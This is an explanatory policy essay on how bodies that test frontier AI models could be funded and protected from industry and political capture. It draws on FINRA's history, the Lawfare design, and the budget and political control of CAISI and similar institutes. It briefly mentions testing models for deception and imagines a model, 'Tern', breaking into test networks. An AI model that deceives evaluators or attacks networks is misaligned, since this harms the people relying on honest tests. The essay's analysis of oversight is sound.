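In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that AI companies fund a body to test their most advanced models. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokers and gets its money from them. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning it makes and enforces rules for its industry under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

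Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The review body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception. Once the tests were shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rules would cover foreign models and models whose weights anyone can download, but not start-ups or academic systems. Most board members would be independent technical experts, and the rest would come from industry, government and the open-source community.

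The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI all praised the plan. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger, a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Hassabis called the administration's signals "very positive" and hoped to have the body running by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

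Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Bloomberg said the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, President Trump had not yet seen it, and it was unclear who would fund the regulator. The voluntary White House accord of September did not create the body Hassabis wanted.

Companies would be paying the organisation that decides whether they may sell their products, which could compromise its independence. Evidence from banks suggests that this would be less of a problem if there were only one such body and every developer had to belong to it. A developer such as Calder could not then threaten to take its fees elsewhere, as it could with competing independent verification organisations.

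The voluntary stage is more worrying because developers could still leave while the body was writing tests that might later become law. A company that expected to fail a proposed test could threaten to leave. A trust like the one behind Meta's Oversight Board would at least secure the body's funding for a few years.

Thirty days is also short. Transluce's and Apollo's pilots at OpenAI both last longer, though each covers only part of what the company does. The body could run standard hacking tests in a month, but it would struggle to find out how a worrying behaviour arose in training unless it started well before the developer finished the model.

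### What happened to FINRA's safeguards

FINRA's history shows what can go wrong. Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), owned the Nasdaq stock market and also policed the dealers who traded on it. At the time, prices moved in eighths of a dollar. Christie and Schultz (1994) found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in an odd eighth. Avoiding odd eighths kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense.

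In 1996 the SEC found that dealers had undue influence over NASD and that it had failed to oversee the market properly. NASD had to agree to 14 undertakings, including one to give the public and others outside the industry substantial representation on its board. The board of FINRA, NASD's successor, still reflects this. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the board has 22 to 25 members, of whom ten come from the industry, one is the chief executive and the rest represent the public.

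In November 2026, FINRA asked the SEC for permission to end the public majority on its board. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that the new board would have 13 to 20 members, with one or two more industry governors than public ones. On the smallest board, the seven industry governors could outvote the five public governors and the chief executive together. On the largest, the ten industry governors would need only the chief executive's vote to defeat all nine public governors.

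FINRA has a reasonable case. It argues that NASD's sale of Nasdaq in 2006 removed the conflict behind the worst abuses, and that professional staff now control enforcement decisions. It also wants more industry expertise on the board, and its audit committee would keep a public majority. But brokers still gain from gentle rules, whoever owns Nasdaq. The request also shows that a public majority may last only as long as the supervising agency wants it. If Congress created an AI body on this model, it could write the public majority into law, so that the industry would need a new act to change it.

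The SEC has grown dissatisfied with another arrangement that relies on self-regulatory organisations. In the same month, it proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, the trade-tracking system that FINRA and the stock exchanges run together. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC said ownership by 29 organisations made the system difficult to administer, and that the system's costs had reached nearly $250 million a year. The SEC would pay its own costs from money that Congress appropriates. The episode weakens the claim that industry bodies are naturally more efficient than government ones, though nobody accused the owners of being lenient with brokers.

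### The safeguards proposed in Lawfare

Thomas (2026) gives the most detailed answer to the worry about capture in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, a Lawfare article. Thomas argues that an industry body could pay AI engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress would never allow for civil servants. Salaries alone for 200 such engineers would cost about $200 million a year, so the body would need a large and steady income.

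Thomas would collect this income from companies that supply computing power, and they would pass the cost on to all their customers. The body would propose its own budget for its government supervisor to approve, and the law would set a minimum and a maximum charge as a share of spending on computing. The minimum would stop the industry from using its friends in government to underfund the body. Spreading the cost would also leave Calder with a smaller share of the bill, and so less influence.

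But some of the largest suppliers of computing power also develop frontier models. Google, for example, would pay the charge as a supplier and submit its models for testing as a developer. The law would also have to cover developers that own their computers, or a company could avoid the charge by building its own data centre.

Thomas wants independent governors to outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors together, so Calder would not be guaranteed a seat. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A company facing a few strict governors would therefore have to wait for their terms to end.

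The weak point in Thomas's plan is how it would choose independent governors. A candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but this rule would let developers block anyone they considered too strict. The supervisor could veto a lenient candidate but not appoint a strict one. The independent governors could therefore all be honest and still come from the half of the field that tends to call a risk "moderate". A better rule would let the industry object to a candidate for stated reasons, such as a conflict of interest, but leave the decision to the independent governors.

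Thomas expects companies to support enforcement because they want the body to examine their rivals. This may be true when a rule hurts one developer more than another. But the Nasdaq dealers were rivals too, and they didn't challenge a habit they all profited from. Five frontier developers might similarly tacitly agree that they don't want examiners reading staff messages.

Companies would also lend employees to the committees that draft the technical rules. These employees would bring knowledge the body's own staff might lack, but there is a risk, as in the Boeing case, that the regulator would hear only what they chose to mention. Thomas would keep full-time staff in charge of examinations, which would help if those staff could check what the committees told them.

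In a similar proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mark answers the capture objection by pointing out that technology companies already influence AI policy through opaque lobbying, which an industry body would replace with a formal, public process. Such a body could make some of the influence easier to see, but companies with seats on its board could keep their lobbyists.

Government supervision is the strongest of Thomas's safeguards. Every rule would need the supervisor's approval, and the supervisor could ask the body to write a rule on a particular subject by a certain date. If the body didn't respond adequately, the supervisor could impose its own rule. It could also punish the body for failing to enforce its rules, and act directly against a developer. The industry would then have a reason to write a serious rule about hacking, since it might like the government's version less.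 But the threat would not be credible if the supervisor had too few specialists to write a competent rule or to notice that the industry's version was weak.

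## What can public money do for AI oversight, and what dependence does it bring?

A government needs staff who understand AI models, whether it tests the models itself or supervises an industry body. The United States has paid for very few. Congress gave CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). METR received more than that in donations in 2024.

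Public money could pay for much more testing, and Calder, the invented developer, could not withhold it after a harsh report on its model Tern. But politicians could withhold it, and a government may have its own reasons to prefer a favourable report.

### Budgets, staff and powers

The table compares three public AI bodies with a nuclear regulator. CAISI's staff are among the 93 people in the AI programme of its parent, NIST, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. The submission lists CAISI's current funding as slightly higher, at $11 million.

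| Body | Annual budget | Staff | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CAISI (US)** | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) | Some of NIST's 93 AI posts (fiscal 2026) | None; companies take part voluntarily |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | £66 million (January 2026 estimate) | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | None; companies take part voluntarily |
| **EU AI Office** | Paid from the European Commission's budget | More than 125 (2025) | Can demand documents and access to models; the Commission can fine developers |
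| **US Nuclear Regulatory Commission** | About $944 million (fiscal 2025) | About 2,800 (fiscal 2025) | Licenses reactors and can shut them down |

The nuclear commission has more than 90 times CAISI's budget, but it inspects plants all year and would need more people than a laboratory that tests a few models even if both were adequately funded. The British institute does much the same job as CAISI on about eight times the budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Anthropic expects to put an average of at least $200 million a year into its evaluation work with Accenture, about 20 times CAISI's budget.

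The EU AI Office has the strongest powers of the three AI bodies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue. Calder, with revenue of $5 billion, could owe up to $150 million. But only some of the office's staff can examine models, because the office has many other duties under the act.

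### No client to lose, but no right of entry

A tax-funded institute has no clients, so it would not lose future work by reporting a fault in Tern's filter, and nobody at Calder can offer it a bigger contract next year.

The centre can still lose access to models, since developers take part by choice. In its budget submission, NIST promises Congress that the centre will publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 if it gets the funding increase it wants, and four if it doesn't. If half of the eight depend on companies sharing unreleased models, the centre has a reason to stay on good terms with those companies, much as METR does.

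Evaluating models that anyone can download avoids this problem, but it may skew what the public learns. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which CAISI assessed in 2026, both come from Chinese companies. If the centre can freely criticise only the models it can download, foreign developers may get most of the bad publicity while American developers negotiate over theirs.

Hiring is also a problem. NIST wants 34 new posts for the centre, and 31 of them would pay either $143,913 or $169,279 a year, close to the ordinary rate for a deep-learning engineer. But Thomas, who designed the Lawfare plan for an industry body, estimated that frontier AI engineers earn about $1 million, enough to pay six people at NIST's rates.

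The budget also assumes that the new posts will be vacant for a quarter of the first year, so the 34 posts would supply only 25 full-time workers that year. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, listed all six of the centre's teams as "not hiring at this time". The page gives no reason, but a shortage of money, a reorganisation or both could explain it.

### Who wants to spend more

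Several American proposals would increase public capacity. Most come from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Larger CAISI budget** | Trump administration | $27 million in fiscal 2027 | Congress must approve it |
| **Bill to put CAISI into law** | Obernolte | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | A House committee approved it in June 2026 |
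| **Amendment to that bill** | Obernolte | $100 million a year | Withdrawn |
| **Wider AI bill** | Obernolte and others | $100 million a year for CAISI, 2027 to 2029 | Sponsors hoped to pass it before January 2027 |
| **National AI Research Resource** | Obernolte | No sum reported | The same committee approved it 29–0 |
| **BRIDGE AI Act** | Vince Fong, Republican of California | No sum reported | Introduced in November 2026 |

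The administration's figure is uncertain by $1 million, since *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports $28 million. The figure for the wider bill comes from Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

An administration's request is a proposal, and a bill that authorises $20 million a year permits Congress to spend it. The centre gets the money only when Congress appropriates it in a separate law. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient", but he withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

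Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. If the centre had money for salaries but had already reached the limit, lifting it could help more than a larger budget. None of these measures would let the centre match frontier companies' pay.

Roll Call reports that his wider draft would establish CAISI in law but also override many state AI laws. That is a drawback for people who prefer strict rules. If the overridden laws included New York's, the country would gain federal testing but could lose the office that New York plans to fund with a charge on developers.

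Some of the money could reach outside evaluators. The administration's increase for CAISI includes about $3 million for research contracts and $0.8 million for grants. Together, these would pay for seven outside audits at $500,000 each. Fenwick, the invented nonprofit, could test Tern without relying on Calder or on donors who fear AI, but it would have to please the officials who award the contracts.

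Public computers could make evaluators less dependent on developers' free credits for some of their work. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and tools. Obernolte fears that without it, large companies might do all advanced AI research "behind closed doors". An evaluator could use these computers to study a model with public weights, but would need Calder to hand over the weights to study Tern.

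The BRIDGE AI Act would invite specialists to work at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. They would come from national laboratories, universities and private companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Borrowing specialists is quicker than training civil servants, but one on loan from Calder would need to stand aside whenever the agency examined Tern.

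The US government has money for AI in general. In July 2026 it pledged $5 billion for the use of AI in government-backed research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). That is 500 times what CAISI receives in a year, though the pledge may cover several years.

### Institutes that a minister can redirect

Neither the US nor the UK institute has its own law to protect it, and governments have changed both without asking their legislatures.

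In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, at President Trump's direction (NIST, 2025). His department complained that others had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, according to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. By March 2026 the centre had five focus areas, two of which were about increasing the use of American AI at home and abroad (NIST, 2026).

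The British government changed its institute four months before the Americans changed theirs. It replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A small body can defensibly concentrate on the gravest dangers, but a researcher halfway through a study of biased hiring software would have learned that her subject was no longer a priority, regardless of her findings.

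A government body's leaders can change as quickly as its mandate. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. It replaced him with Chris Fall before Burns had finished joining, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall, an energy official in Trump's first term, resigned in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The director of NIST has since run the centre alongside his main job.

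The White House has also become more involved in the centre's daily work. In October, The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials later told AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The centre still officially answers to the director of NIST.

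The critics' fear that politics could suppress the centre's findings is hard to confirm. The centre had stopped publishing by August, when Congress began to ask why, so the October move can't have been the cause. The White House's earlier role might have been, as might the loss of a director in July or a shortage of staff. Nobody has produced a report that an official altered or suppressed, but outsiders can't check for interference while the centre publishes nothing.

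Yearly budgets add a slower kind of pressure. MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal* reports that the administration tried to cut NIST's funding for fiscal 2026 and Congress refused. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for a cut of about 28%, excluding projects added by individual lawmakers, but wanted to more than double CAISI's share. The prospect of more money gives the centre's managers a reason to stay in the administration's favour.

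A late budget can do as much harm as a cut. Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, but six weeks later the Senate's spending bill for NIST was still a committee draft. When Congress is late, agencies usually either close or continue at roughly the previous year's funding. A manager who needs to hire 34 new people can't safely make offers until she knows her budget.

Industry can influence these decisions too. AP reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request may be sincere, since a competent public tester could reassure OpenAI's customers. But if developers' requests are part of why lawmakers increase the centre's budget, they could stop asking after a harsh report from the centre.

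### The government as buyer, promoter and owner

A government that tests AI also buys it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Verma, Salha and colleagues, describes contracts worth up to $200 million each that the Pentagon awarded to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 2025. A fault in Tern would embarrass a general who had just bought it for his intelligence staff. But a buyer also has good reason to want faults found before soldiers rely on the product, so a purchase can encourage strict testing if the testers report early enough.

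A dispute between buyer and seller is harder to keep out of an evaluation. In early 2026, Anthropic resisted demands for wider military use of its models, which it feared might include mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and some agencies turned to OpenAI. If CAISI had then published a harsh report on Anthropic's next model, readers would have wondered whether the report was punishment, even if all its numbers were right.

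Officials who oversee AI policy can also work for departments that buy AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, according to 24 Ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale do të raportojë*, an Albanian summary of AP's reporting. Michael's department also buys AI.

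The second conflict comes from promoting national companies. According to NIST, CAISI's official tasks include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" (SI stands for superintelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI). The administration wants to increase the centre's funding by $16 million, of which $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". An evaluator can measure whether a model refuses political questions, but the administration is also asking CAISI for evidence that supports a policy.

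The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974 and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The industry's troubles still affected the new commission, as its delay over the cracked Davis-Besse reactor showed, but nobody there had a duty to promote nuclear power. Congress could similarly leave model testing with CAISI and move the promotion of American AI to another office.

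The third conflict would arise if the government owned shares in AI companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that companies with more than $200 million in AI receipts hand over half their equity, and that a public fund pay the returns to Americans. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* also describes objections from Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. DeHaven argues that a government can't remain a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns, because it also buys from them, taxes them and investigates them. He also criticises the Trump administration, which has sought stakes in steel, rare-earth and chip companies.

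Suppose Calder is worth $100 billion and the public fund owns half of it. A report on Tern that lowered the share price by 2% would cost the fund $1 billion, or 100 times CAISI's present budget. Every citizen who expected a payment would have a small reason to resent the report. Sanders could point out that citizens would also have more reason than private shareholders to want strict tests, because they would suffer from an attack on a hospital. But the loss on the shares would be immediate and visible, while the attack might never happen.

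### Is political control a fault?

There is a good case for keeping a public institute under elected control. It spends taxpayers' money and may influence whether people can use a product, so voters should be able to change its direction. If no politician could redirect it, it might end up serving its own experts, who share training, friends and sometimes former employers with staff at the companies they test.

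The administration openly prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised this approach when the administration announced its accord with six companies. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and an independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they have kept to the accord, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). Voters who dislike relying on auditors that the companies choose can vote against it.

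More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November 2026 said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress and promised to investigate AI companies. The new majorities can demand to know why CAISI stopped publishing, whereas a private evaluator's donors might never ask it such a question. They may find it harder to pass laws, since Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of AI legislation uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

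Closeness to the president may also help the centre. Some people told AP that it could bring more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move. If the centre discovered that Tern could break into hospitals, a director who could reach the president that afternoon would be more useful than one who had to write to a department.

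But this defence supports control over some decisions better than others. Elected officials should choose which dangers to study and how much risk the country will accept. If Tern breaks into 12 of 50 test networks, a minister may decide that 12 is tolerable and answer for it at the next election. She should not report 8 instead, or keep the result secret until Tern is on sale, because voters need the true number to judge her decision.

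### Ways to protect a public evaluator

Longer funding would protect the institute from a budget cut in any one year. Obernolte's bill names amounts up to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate them. Letting the institute keep unspent money for later years would be safer. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) would give another part of the Commerce Department, the International Trade Administration, until September 2028 to spend $102 million of its $590 million. With such a reserve, CAISI could finish a two-year study of Tern even if the early results annoyed the White House.

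Fixed terms would protect the director. Verma and colleagues, a group of student fellows at Dartmouth, propose a new federal AI agency with some of the Federal Reserve's insulation from short-term politics. The president would nominate the members of its review board and both houses of Congress would confirm them, for terms of two to four years. Those terms are too short, because one president could replace the whole board. Federal Reserve governors serve staggered 14-year terms. US courts have also narrowed Congress's power to stop a president from dismissing agency heads, so even a long term might protect a director less than the law suggests.

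A less familiar safeguard is a limit on reorganisation. The 2026 spending deal barred agencies from shifting funds to relocate staff, or to cut a programme's employees or money by more than 5%, without Congress's approval. This could stop an administration from quietly emptying an institute of staff, but it may not stop informal instructions, which require no change to funding or staffing.

A duty to publish is probably the cheapest protection. The law could require CAISI to publish the result of each evaluation within 90 days or explain to Congress why it hadn't. The centre could leave out details that would help an attacker. It should also have to list every evaluation it begins, because officials could otherwise hide a bad result by never finishing the report.

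The ROOT CAUSE Act, another of the House Republicans' November bills, includes a similar idea. It would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, and make the board publish its criteria for choosing which incidents to investigate. The public could then see if the board ignored an incident that met the criteria. But a majority of the board would have to approve each investigation, so members could still vote against an awkward one. The board also could not enforce its recommendations.

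When testing is voluntary, publishing the results can make developers less willing to take part. If Calder knew that a bad result would appear within 90 days, it might stop sharing its models before release. A government that wants to publish results and still test models before release therefore needs a legal right to test, as the EU has, or something to offer developers in return, such as permission to sell to federal agencies.

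Mixed funding would stop any one payer from controlling the whole budget. Stein and colleagues recommend funding AI institutes and external auditors with both public money and industry fees. The International Trade Administration already has mixed funding on a small scale, with $12 million of its budget coming from fees in the Senate draft. If an AI institute received $25 million from Congress and $25 million from a levy, and Congress then halved its share, the institute would lose a quarter of its income, rather than the half it would lose if Congress were its only funder. No developer could take back what it had already paid.

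Mixed funding protects the institute much less if both payers want the same result. An administration that hopes to sell American AI abroad and a company that hopes to release Tern next month would both welcome a reassuring report. Money from another country's government might better protect a nonprofit evaluator's independence, because a British or European official has little to gain from praising an American model. METR already has some income of this kind and could keep testing American models if the US government stopped paying for such work, as long as the companies still gave it access.
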